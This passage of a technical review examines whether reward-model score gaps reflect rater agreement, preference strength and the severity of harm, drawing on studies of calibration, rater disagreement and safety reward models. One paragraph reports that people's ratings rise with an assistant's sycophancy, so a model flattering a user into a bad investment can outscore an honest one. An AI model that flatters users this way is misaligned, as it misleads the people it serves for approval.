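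The order is sensible, and the first improvement is certainly bigger in quality. Whitfill and Slocum also call it much more important. But a user who receives "#NAME?" can see that something has gone wrong and will probably ask again, so the error wastes only a few seconds. The labeler valued avoiding it about 49 times as highly as the better explanation of the nuclear family. A plausible but wrong dose could do far more damage than "#NAME?" because the user would not ask again.

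Whitfill and Slocum also say that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of amounts overall, whereas the real distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. This is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because in the usual derivation the logistic curve describes random errors in judging a single pair. CardinalPrefs pools thousands of different pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model makes no assumption about how utility differences vary from pair to pair. A better test would collect many amounts for one pair and see how they are distributed.

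In another check, they trained one model on the amounts and another on choices alone, then compared how well each predicted amounts it hadn't seen. The first model's mean squared error was 56% lower. Some of this improvement could come from learning the typical size of the amounts, which reduces squared error even if a model can't tell large amounts from small ones. The correlation between predicted and actual amounts would separately measure how well each model tells them apart.

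### How far raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement on such scales with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if raters always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size, so a four-step difference counts 16 times as much as a one-step difference.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculate a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they use the difference between the two responses' 1–5 helpfulness ratings and include pairs that Nvidia had removed because annotators disagreed too much. Wang and colleagues report higher values for the later strength labels, but most of the increase comes from filtering.

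| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, slight or significant preference | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, differences between 1–5 ratings | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, strength labels before filtering | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2, without outlying labels and widely split pairs | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2, also without pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

The filtered values describe only the labels that were kept, so they are a poor guide to how well two new raters would agree. In CardinalPrefs, agreement between labelers on a small separate set was about 67%.

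HelpSteer2's strength labels correlate at 0.90 with the differences between helpfulness ratings. But the same annotators gave both, one after the other, so the correlation partly reflects their wish to be consistent. The comparisons do add some detail, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

Much of the disagreement is about taste. Zhang and colleagues recorded the likely causes of opposing preferences between raters, often several for one pair. Among the pairs they examined, the preferred amount of detail was a cause in 38% from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2, while factual and other errors were a cause in 14% and 24%. They note that raters may miss an error or disagree about its impact. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly preferred by at least one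 rater. As with the two retirement poems, these strong preferences partly cancel out.

### Response time and agreement as signals of strength

A developer can also infer how strong a preference is from data that raters produce without being asked, such as response time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites drift-diffusion models, which psychologists use to explain why people decide faster when their preferences are stronger. In these models, a rater accumulates noisy evidence for one response or the other and decides when the total reaches a threshold.

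Let v be the average speed at which evidence builds up for the response the rater likes more, and let a be the threshold. If the noise has size 1, the chance of picking that response and the average decision time are

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)) and T = (a/v) · tanh(av).

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2av. The second adds information, especially when choices are nearly unanimous:

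| Strength of preference (v) | Threshold (a) | Picks the preferred response | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | Nearly 100% | 0.50 |

Doubling the preference strength from 2 to 4 barely changes the choices but halves the response time. But the more cautious rater in the last row, who has the stronger preference, takes about as long as the less cautious rater in the second row, so response times are hard to compare between people. They also include reading time, so a quick choice between two haikus and a slow one between two legal memos may reflect equally strong preferences.

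Caution is a particular problem when measuring stakes. A rater who realizes that a mistake could be dangerous may want more evidence before deciding, which raises the decision threshold *a*. The extra time would make the preference look weaker, even though the rater took longer because the stakes were high.

Kaufmann and colleagues account for differences between people by comparing response times only within groups. In their MultiPref experiment, each group contained pairs of similar length judged by the same person, but response time was still not a useful signal of preference strength. They suggest this is because the measured time included filling in other labels and writing justifications. They also compared the slight or significant labels only within one rater, since one person may call a difference significant that another would call slight. Using these labels raised scores on RewardBench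 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Agreement between raters, weighted by the strength of their preferences, worked better, with a gain of 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues count a significant preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtract preferences for the other response, and divide by the number of raters, including those who declared a tie. Four slight preferences for one response give 0.5, as do two significant preferences for it and two ties.

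Some of the gain may have come from having more raters. The ordinary reward model learned from one randomly chosen judgment per pair, while the agreement measure used all four, so it could show when the chosen judgment was a minority view. The meaning of agreement also depends on the task, since raters may disagree about a poem because their tastes differ but about a dose because they don't know the answer. Kaufmann and colleagues did not group pairs for this measure, though grouping them by type of task might help.

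### What these measures leave out

A rater can't put a value on an error they haven't noticed. Someone who misses a tenfold dosing error might offer 50 cents for the response with friendlier wording, even if that response contains the error.

Removing outlier labels is reasonable when they are careless clicks, but it can also discard the only label that reflects the stakes. HelpSteer2 keeps the three most similar labels for each pair and averages them. Suppose four annotators compare two responses that recommend different doses, and only one notices that the dose in Response 2 is dangerous. She marks Response 1 as much better, which the dataset codes as −3. The others prefer the style of Response 2 and give labels of 1, 1 and 2. The procedure drops her label and the average of the rest rounds to 1, so the dangerous response is recorded as slightly better.

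Paying raters to be honest would not necessarily help. Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism, in which a person states the most they would pay for an item and a price is then drawn at random. If the price is no higher than their bid, they buy the item at that price. Otherwise they buy nothing. Someone who values an item at $6 should bid $6, because a bid of $8 could make them pay $7 for it, and a bid of $4 could lose them the chance to buy it for $5. This rewards people for reporting their current valuation accurately, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find out what the item is really worth. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that the mechanism can fail to reveal people's informed values when information is too hard to get. A rater might need 20 minutes to check a dose in a response, and few would do that when only a dollar or two is at stake.

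The payments in CardinalPrefs were also hypothetical, and people may state a different amount from what they would really pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum agree that real payments would be ideal but say they are difficult to arrange for language models, and cite earlier experiments in which real and hypothetical amounts were not very different. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the bias if labelers overstated every amount by 30%, but not if they overstated some amounts more than others. For example, a labeler who wants to seem responsible might offer $50 for safer medical advice and $1 for better prose, when they would really pay $5 and $1.

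Real incentives don't guarantee accurate amounts either. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) tested the method on an object whose value was known. People stated higher prices when the object was worth more, but the prices were inaccurate, apparently partly because some people misunderstood the procedure. Such data could show that one improvement is worth more than another without showing how many times more, and trade-offs between prompts depend on that ratio.

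Two recent studies used the BDM procedure with AI models, though neither collected the money people bid. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people rated text from four models and bid up to $15 for access to their favorite. Their bids weren't significantly related to how well written they thought the text was, and 12.8% bid nothing. People won't pay for information they can get free elsewhere, so a bid of zero doesn't mean that nothing was at stake.

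Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people talk to four models, rate each conversation from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. People's ratings and bids agreed on the best model 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% for their ratings and explicit rankings. The bids seem to measure much the same thing as the ratings, which is how much people liked the conversation. With length and other traits held fixed, ratings rose by 2.25 points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy on a 10-point scale. An assistant that flatters someone into a bad investment could therefore get a higher rating than one that talks them out of it.

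Willingness to pay also leaves out harm to others, unless the labeler cares about it. If an angry post includes a neighbor's address, the neighbor might pay far more to keep it out than the writer would to include it, but CardinalPrefs asks only what the labeler would spend to get a response. Even when the harm would fall on the user, the labeler has to imagine the user's situation. A healthy 20-year-old, for example, may have to imagine being the parent of a sick child.

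### Experts, budgets and common reference points

The most direct remedy for missed errors is to use raters who can spot them. HelpSteer2's guidelines tell annotators to search the internet when unsure whether an answer is correct, and half of MultiPref's raters have relevant degrees. But expertise doesn't fix the wording of the question. A pharmacist who follows the HelpSteer2 guidelines would still give a fatal error and a harmless one the same label if each made a response incorrect.

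A fixed budget would make labelers weigh improvements against one another and discourage them from offering large sums for everything. An illustration in Whitfill and Slocum's paper shows labelers dividing a fixed sum across all prompts, but the labeling instructions don't mention a budget, and the conclusion leaves the idea to future work. With 100 points to divide among three improvements, a labeler might give 95 to a corrected dose, 4 to a better cover letter and 1 to a spelling fix. But the values would depend on the batch, because a labeler who saw only spelling fixes would still divide 100 points among them.

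Including the same few reference pairs in every batch would help with this and with the similar problem of dividing by standard deviations. If every labeler assigned values to the same spelling fix and the same corrected dose, a developer could convert their other answers to a common scale and check whether they agreed on the ratio between the values of those two fixes. Whitfill and Slocum use a simple version of this for some items, where they set the value of a reference improvement to 1.

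To measure stakes, developers would have to ask a different question. They could tell an expert what is wrong with each response and ask how much harm the user and others would suffer if the user acted on it. The expert's answer would not depend on whether ordinary raters notice the error or on which response they would enjoy reading.

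## Whether score gaps follow rater agreement and rated strength

Training on the Bradley-Terry loss should push each score gap toward the log odds that a rater picks the higher-scoring response. Researchers test this by measuring how well calibrated reward models are. Fewer studies compare score gaps with how strongly people prefer one response to another.

### What calibration measures

A score gap of 1.10 implies a 75% probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. The model is perfectly calibrated if raters pick the higher-scoring response in 75% of the pairs with that gap, and if the rate at every other gap also matches the probability that gap implies.

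The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predicted probabilities into bins, find how far the average prediction in each bin is from the observed frequency, and average these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, f_b is the observed frequency and p_b is the average prediction. An invented example with 1,000 pairs shows how it works:

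| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Raters who chose the higher-scoring response | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 500 | 60% | 58% | 0.010 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 74% | 0.018 |
| 90–100% | 200 | 96% | 85% | 0.022 |

In the top bin, the typical score gap is nearly twice as wide as it should be, even though the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.05. A prediction of 96% corresponds to a gap of 3.18, while agreement of 85% corresponds to a gap of 1.73.

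A low ECE is even weaker evidence that very wide gaps are the right size, because the ECE measures errors in probability. If a model predicts 99.9% agreement on pairs where the true figure is 99%, its error is only 0.009, but its score gap is 6.91 when it should be 4.60.

Averaging within bins can also hide errors that cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains this with weather forecasts. Suppose two kinds of forecast both give a 30% chance of rain, but it rains after 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. If the two are equally common, it rains after 30% of the forecasts overall, so they look accurate. Similarly, a reward model could give an average probability of 75% to both recipes and medical answers when raters agree on 90% of the recipes and 60% of the medical answers.

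A model can be calibrated without distinguishing pairs that raters agree on from pairs that divide them. If raters are unanimous on half of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving its preferred response a 75% probability on every pair, as long as it prefers the unanimous choice wherever there is one. Its score gaps match agreement on average, but they are too small for the unanimous pairs and too large for the split ones.

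### How well calibrated reward models are

Implied probabilities only make sense if scores are in log odds, and some reward models use other units. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models, measured the score gaps of two 8-billion-parameter models on the same pairs. The average gaps were between 4 and 10 for the Skywork model and between 0.02 and 0.10 for ArmoRM. If these gaps are read as log odds, they imply agreement of 98% to 99.995% for Skywork and 50.5% to 52.5% for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's small gaps don't show that it predicts almost even splits, because its score combines 19 separate objectives, with weights that depend on the prompt, and there is no reason to expect the result to be in log odds.

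A developer can often correct a mismatch like this by dividing all the scores by one constant, chosen to fit a separate set of human choices. This technique, called temperature scaling, can greatly improve calibration, but it doesn't change the ratio between any two gaps. If the gap for a misspelled recipe is 20 times the gap for a dangerous dose before rescaling, it is still 20 times that gap afterwards.

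Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most items have one correct response and three incorrect ones. They convert the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options:

P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

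Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 76%, 10%, 10% and 4%. (The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, which could give negative probabilities. This is presumably a misprint, and the results depend on the actual calculation having included them.) The paper then pools the predictions for all four positions, sorts them into ten bins and compares each bin's average with how often those responses were correct.

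Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the relationship was imperfect. Good calibration alone would not be much of an achievement here, since exactly a quarter of the responses are correct and a model could get an ECE of zero by giving every response a 25% chance of being best.

Thies and colleagues also compared the models' calibration ranking with their ranking in each category of the benchmark. The correlation was strongest for safety and for "focus", which tests whether a reward model can detect off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that safety and focus allow degrees of correctness, whereas a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong. The safety correlation means that models with better overall calibration tend to rank higher on the safety items, not that score gaps are best calibrated on safety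 questions.

These results concern correctness rather than rater agreement, and the two can conflict. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of medical answers, 55% of raters pick the one with the right dose. A model that predicts raters perfectly gives that answer a probability of 55% each time. It is calibrated to the raters' choices but badly underconfident about correctness, because the answer it favors is right every time. A model calibrated to correctness would need much wider score gaps on these pairs, and would then overestimate how often raters pick the right answer.

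### Uncertain scores and divided raters

A narrow gap can mean that raters are divided, or that the model has too little data to predict which response they prefer. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models designed to separate the two by giving each response both a score and a range of plausible scores. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, each plus or minus 0.5, the gap is 1 but could plausibly be from 0 to 2. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then 73%, with a range from 50% to 88%.

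Researchers can produce such a range in several ways. They can train a group of small prediction layers, or a group of lightweight adapters that modify the whole network, and measure how much their scores differ. They can also switch off random parts of the network and measure how much the score changes, or treat the last layer's weights as uncertain and calculate how this affects the score.

In *RewardUQ*, no method was consistently best, and results depended more on the size of the underlying language model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model. In the detailed calibration results for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1, the level above which Thies and colleagues suggest calling pairwise predictions clearly uncalibrated. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, so most of their score gaps were close to zero.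 Their more confident predictions were slightly too confident. Gains diminished as model size increased, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

This is encouraging, but the test was partly selective because the researchers tuned each method on validation data and considered only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on that data. The main training data, UltraFeedback, also consists of AI feedback. A low ECE on the benchmark therefore doesn't establish that score gaps match how often people would agree.

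The width of the range is not directly connected to stakes. A reward model might have a narrow range for a common spelling mistake and a wide one for an unusual drug. The wide range would be a reason to consult an expert about the drug, but it would be just as wide if the drug were harmless.

### Pairs that divide raters

Comparing score gaps on pairs that raters agree about with gaps on pairs they disagree about is a sharper test than overall calibration. Zhang and colleagues did this with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which record several people's judgments of each pair. They call preferences diverging when raters disagree about which response is better, excluding pairs where everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 meet this definition.

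They compared these pairs with two other groups. In "high-agreement preferences", no rater rejected the response that the majority chose. In "high-agreement ties", most raters said neither response was better. A calibrated model that could distinguish all three kinds of pair would give the widest score gaps to high-agreement preferences, gaps near zero to ties and even splits, and a moderate gap of about 1.1 to a three-to-one split.

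Zhang and colleagues trained their own reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Some used the Bradley-Terry loss, and others learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings. For each type, they trained one version on a single aggregated label per pair and another on every rater's label. They tested these models on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. They also tested two larger public models, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on HelpSteer2.

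The table gives the average preference probability for Bradley-Terry models and the average score gap for the others. In both cases, a higher number means the model favors one response more strongly.

| Reward model | Test data | Measure | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B | MultiPref | Gap | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Skywork 27B | MultiPref | Probability | 0.84 | 0.76 |
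| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | MultiPref | Probability | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | MultiPref | Probability | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | HelpSteer2 | Probability | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | Probability | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Rating prediction, aggregated labels | HelpSteer2 | Gap | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Rating prediction, all labels | HelpSteer2 | Gap | 0.68 | 0.34 |

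Every model gave its higher-scored response a higher average probability when raters agreed on a preference than when they agreed on a tie, so score gaps follow agreement to some extent. The difference is small for Skywork, whose probabilities of 0.84 and 0.76 correspond to gaps of roughly 1.7 and 1.2. Because the probability is always for the higher-scored response, it can't fall below 0.5, and any noise in the scores raises the average. Even so, 0.76 is far above the 0.5 that equal scores would give.

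Training on every rater's label, instead of one combined label per pair, made the models less decisive. This makes sense because combining the labels turns a three-to-one vote into a single vote for the winner. A Bradley-Terry model trained on many such pairs should predict near-certain agreement, even though only 75% of raters agreed.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when raters' preferences diverged as when raters agreed, even if the models were trained on every label. The model that predicted aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings did make some distinction. Its average score gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between 1.57 on agreed preferences and 0.86 on agreed ties. But the average rose to 1.34 on pairs where each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, and those pairs should have had some of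 the narrowest gaps if gaps followed agreement.

One possible explanation is that the score gap depends on how different the two responses are. Given a 50-word answer and a 350-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, some raters may strongly prefer the short one and others the long one. If the training data slightly favor long answers, the large difference in length could produce a wide score gap despite this disagreement.

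Zhang and colleagues also tested whether narrow score gaps could identify pairs on which raters' preferences strongly diverged. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen non-diverging one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing, even though they picked the response that raters preferred about 65–68% of the time.

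Better detection of rater disagreement wouldn't necessarily make score gaps track stakes more closely. In one MultiPref example, the user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says physical discipline is not acceptable, the other lists acceptable methods, and raters disagreed about which was better. If they were evenly split, a calibrated score gap would be zero, but the choice of response could still matter a good deal for the animal.

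### Separating strength from disagreement

Zhang and colleagues got better results by having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model predicts a mean and variance for each response's score, which together give a mean and variance for the gap between two responses. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything wider as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the share of raters who chose it.

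An ordinary score gap should be zero both for two nearly identical recipes and for two retirement poems that divide raters evenly. A model of this kind can represent the difference through the spread, as in this invented example, which uses normal distributions:

| | Two similar recipes | Two divisive poems |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.4 | 2 |
| Raters who declare a tie | 79% | 20% |
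| Raters with a slight preference | 21% | 35% |
| Raters with a significant preference | Under 0.1% | 45% |

This version predicted which response raters preferred about as accurately as the ordinary models did. Its AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts the share of raters who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both versions are real improvements, but they are still fairly weak detectors.

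The labels also tie the gap to rated strength, with 1.5 as the boundary between "slightly better" and "significantly better", so this gap comes closer to measuring strength than a Bradley-Terry gap does. But the evaluation covered accuracy and the detection of disagreement, not whether raters had stronger preferences on pairs with a predicted gap of 2 than on pairs with a gap of 1. The scale also has the same limits as the labels, because raters can call a difference in layout significant.

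Language models that compare two responses and give a verdict have a similar problem, although they produce no score gap. Zhang and colleagues tested one widely used judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, 74% where their preferences diverged, and 43% where they agreed on a tie. The judge seems to detect when two responses are equally good, but not when people would disagree about them.

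### Earlier comparisons with GPT-4's judgments

Two 2024 studies reported that score gaps carry information about preference strength. Both used GPT-4's judgments as a reference, and both provide less information about strength than they may seem to.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each with the data in a different random order. They averaged the ten score gaps for each pair of responses, counting a gap as negative if a model favored the response the human rater had rejected. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs.

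They called this average the preference strength. To check it, they sorted validation pairs by their average gap, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label each pair again. GPT-4's label matched the original human label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest average gaps, 54.4% where the average was near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. The average gap therefore predicts well whether a second judge would choose the same response. This is evidence only about agreement, because GPT-4 chose the better response without rating how much better it was. GPT-4 and the reward models may also share some preferences, which would raise their agreement.

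The size of the gap varied most across the ten models at the two extremes. In one example, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other provides an address. The average gap in favor of the refusal was 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The implied odds are roughly 3,500 to 1 at one standard deviation below the average and roughly 26,000 to 1 at one above, about a sevenfold difference. Changing the order of the training data was enough to produce differences this large.

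The singer could suffer real harm if the address were right, so a wide gap is desirable here. But one response begins with "No" and the other with "Yes", so they are very easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues suspect that pairs with very wide gaps often contain simple patterns like this. When they trained a new reward model on only the tenth of the data with the widest gaps, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero, but the model did not perform best on the validation set.

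*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) compares the distribution of reward models' score gaps with GPT-4's ratings of preference strength. GPT-4 rated part of the same Anthropic dataset on a four-point scale from "negligibly better/unsure" to "distinctly superior". Its ratings were spread across the scale, while the score gaps clustered around zero. Qin and colleagues interpret the clustering as a lack of confidence that leaves the models unable to separate good responses from bad ones.

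A simpler explanation for the narrow score gaps is that calibrated models must produce them when they can't predict people's choices very well. The models compared chose the preferred response between 59% and 72% of the time. If a calibrated model is right 72% of the time, it must give its favored response an average probability of 72%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 in log odds. For the weakest model, the gap is about 0.4. The four-point scale and the log-odds scores also use different units, so we wouldn't expect their distributions to look alike.

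Qin and colleagues then trained a reward model with the loss function Meta used for Llama 2, requiring a wider score gap where GPT-4 rated the preference as stronger. Accuracy on the dataset's test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%. With this loss, a wide gap may mean that nearly everyone prefers one response or that GPT-4 rated the preference as strong. Making gaps follow rated strength can therefore make them worse estimates of rater agreement.

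### Predicting what people would pay

A perfectly calibrated reward model gives a spelling fix and a correction to dangerous medical advice the same score gap if raters agree equally about both. Testing whether gaps also follow strength of preference therefore requires a separate measure of how much people care about each difference.

In Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay data, a model trained on the amounts had 56% lower error than one trained only on choices. How strongly this suggests that ordinary score gaps don't follow preference strength depends on whether the choice-only model's gaps were first put on the same scale as the amounts, because a Bradley-Terry gap is in log odds and need not match a sum of money.

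Suppose three improvements are worth 1, 2 and 3 units to a labeler. An ordinal model gives them gaps of 2, 4 and 6, which are proportional to their values. A second model predicts 2 for all three, so it can't distinguish them.

| | Improvement worth 1 | Improvement worth 2 | Improvement worth 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal model, before rescaling | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Model that always predicts 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
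| Ordinal model, after rescaling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Before rescaling, the model that always predicts 2 has an error 86% lower than the ordinal model's, even though the ordinal model has learned the relative values perfectly. A fair comparison would first multiply all the ordinal model's gaps by the constant that fits the amounts best. If d is a gap and v is the amount for the same pair, this constant is

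c = Σ(d · v) / Σ(d²),

with both sums taken over a separate set of pairs, so that the test pairs remain unseen. Any advantage that the other model still had would come from better predictions of the relative amounts. Without this step, the 56% figure could reflect a difference in units, a real failure to learn strength, or both.

Multiplying the score gaps by a constant wouldn't help with the spelling error and the medical advice. If the two improvements are worth 1 and 1,000 and both have gaps of 4.6, the best constant is about 109, which gives a predicted value of about 500 for each. The model's predictions of rater agreement would still be exactly right.

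Even if a reward model correctly predicted how strongly labelers preferred one response over the other in every comparison, its score differences could still differ from the stakes wherever labelers had missed an error.

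## Whether score gaps grow with the severity of harm

To test whether score gaps grow with the severity of harm, researchers need a measure that grades harm by severity and doesn't come from raters' preferences. A reward model that always scores safe advice above dangerous advice might still show the same gap whether the dangerous advice could cause a burnt finger or a fatal electric shock. The closest existing studies either don't grade harm by severity or don't measure the scores of an ordinary reward model.

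### Sound advice and harmful advice

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, used a leading open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to score 799 pairs of answers to requests for advice. A language model wrote a plausible but harmful answer to each request, then separately wrote a sound answer with similar length and hedging. The sound answer scored higher in every pair.

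| Topic | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Relationships | 43.6 |
| Technology and security | 39.6 |
| Sports | 38.4 |
| Finance | 37.3 |
| Law | 37.1 |
| Medicine | 35.9 |
| Careers | 33.7 |
| Home and DIY safety | 31.0 |

Home safety had the smallest score gap, which would be surprising if gaps grew with danger, since bad advice about wiring can kill someone. But nobody graded how harmful each answer was, and the bad relationship advice may just have been more obviously bad than the bad home safety advice.

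The same reward model's average score gap was only about 1 for pairs of sound medical answers that differed in politeness, although gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. Harmful advice therefore seems to lower a score much more than impoliteness does, so score gaps loosely track stakes. This isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to stakes, because people probably agree much more about harmful advice than about politeness.

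The size of the gaps also changed with additional training, even though the advice being scored and the harm it could do stayed the same. Puri and Prakash trained the reward model further on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labeled as chosen. The average gap between sound and harmful advice fell from 37.1 to 3.0, although the sound answer still scored higher in about 90% of pairs. The gaps shrank by different proportions, with the gap for relationships going from 1.4 times the gap for home safety to 2.1 times.

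### Harm in the internal representation

A reward model might contain information about severity that its scores don't reflect. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that the final layer converts into a score. They kept the reward model fixed and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from those numbers. If the probe is accurate on new responses, the representation contains information about the label.

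Their harm labels come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has four levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Minor harm, such as slight personal discomfort, with no law broken |
| 2 | Moderate harm, which can include the death of individuals |
| 3 | Severe harm, such as large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage |

Huo and colleagues merged some of these levels. The easier version of their test has two classes, harmful and harmless. The harder version has a separate class for minor harm but combines levels 2 and 3, so neither version tests whether a representation distinguishes responses that could kill one person from responses that could kill thousands.

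The table gives the probe's accuracy for three reward models and for language models of similar size that had no training on preference data.

| Model | Trained on preferences | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No | 80.4% | 75.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | Yes | 54.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | No | 78.1% | 73.1% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | Yes | 54.5% | 45.5% |
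| Gemma 2 2B | No | 68.7% | 68.4% |

Huo and colleagues take the generally high accuracies on harm to mean that many reward models capture it well, even at a subtle level. The three-class results only weakly support the claim about subtle harm, because only 950 of roughly 12,000 training responses are labeled as minor harm. If the test set has the same proportions, a probe that never predicted minor harm could still be right about 92% of the time.

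Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the score depends on severity. Suppose the representation contains only two numbers, one for severity and one for warmth of tone, and the final layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 5. A probe could read severity exactly, but the score would depend only on tone. Similarly, probes can detect harm fairly well in the representations of the language models that haven't been trained to score responses.

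Huo and colleagues provide some evidence that the information about harm matters in practice. They trained ten reward models and used each one to train a language model. Probe accuracy on harm correlated above 0.8 with how often the resulting language model's responses beat the original's on harmlessness. But the reward models had learned from different amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data could have improved both the representations and the scores without one causing the other.

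### A reward model trained on severity

A developer can also train a reward model to respond to severity. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a conversation together with written safety guidelines and scores how safe the last response is under those guidelines. The developer can change the guidelines without retraining the model.

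Its severity training uses pairs of guidelines. For a category such as violence, a language model lists types of violation and ranks them by repeatedly picking the most severe one left. A language model then writes increasingly strict guidelines, with the first forbidding only the most severe type, the next forbidding the two most severe, and so on. For example, a lenient guideline might forbid only descriptions of severed body parts, while a stricter one also forbids threats.

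Language models don't always write the guideline they were asked for, so Jiang and colleagues checked each pair on real conversations. A stricter guideline should catch everything that a more lenient one catches. The researchers ran a safety classifier under both guidelines and estimated how often conversations flagged under the lenient one were also flagged under the strict one. They kept the pair only if the lower confidence bound on this rate was above 95%. Even with no exceptions, a pair would need at least 59 flagged conversations to pass. When they inspected 100 of the kept pairs, 85% were in the intended order.

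The training data then contain the same conversation under both guidelines, and the model learns to score it differently under each. The difference between these scores measures how much the score depends on the strictness of the rules. It is not a score gap in the usual sense, because the response doesn't change.

The table shows how often each model ordered pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The first two columns use guideline pairs built from two conversation datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. The last column uses ordinary pairs of responses from Safe-RLHF in which one response is safer.

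| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier | 65.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.2% |
| Full configurable model | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |
| Without invented safety categories | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Without invented categories or severity pairs | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |

The invented categories are extra rules, written for particular conversations, that help the model adapt to unfamiliar guidelines. Removing them made little difference here. Removing the severity pairs as well lowered performance by 8 to 18 percentage points, so the model's ability to order these pairs came mostly from training on severity.

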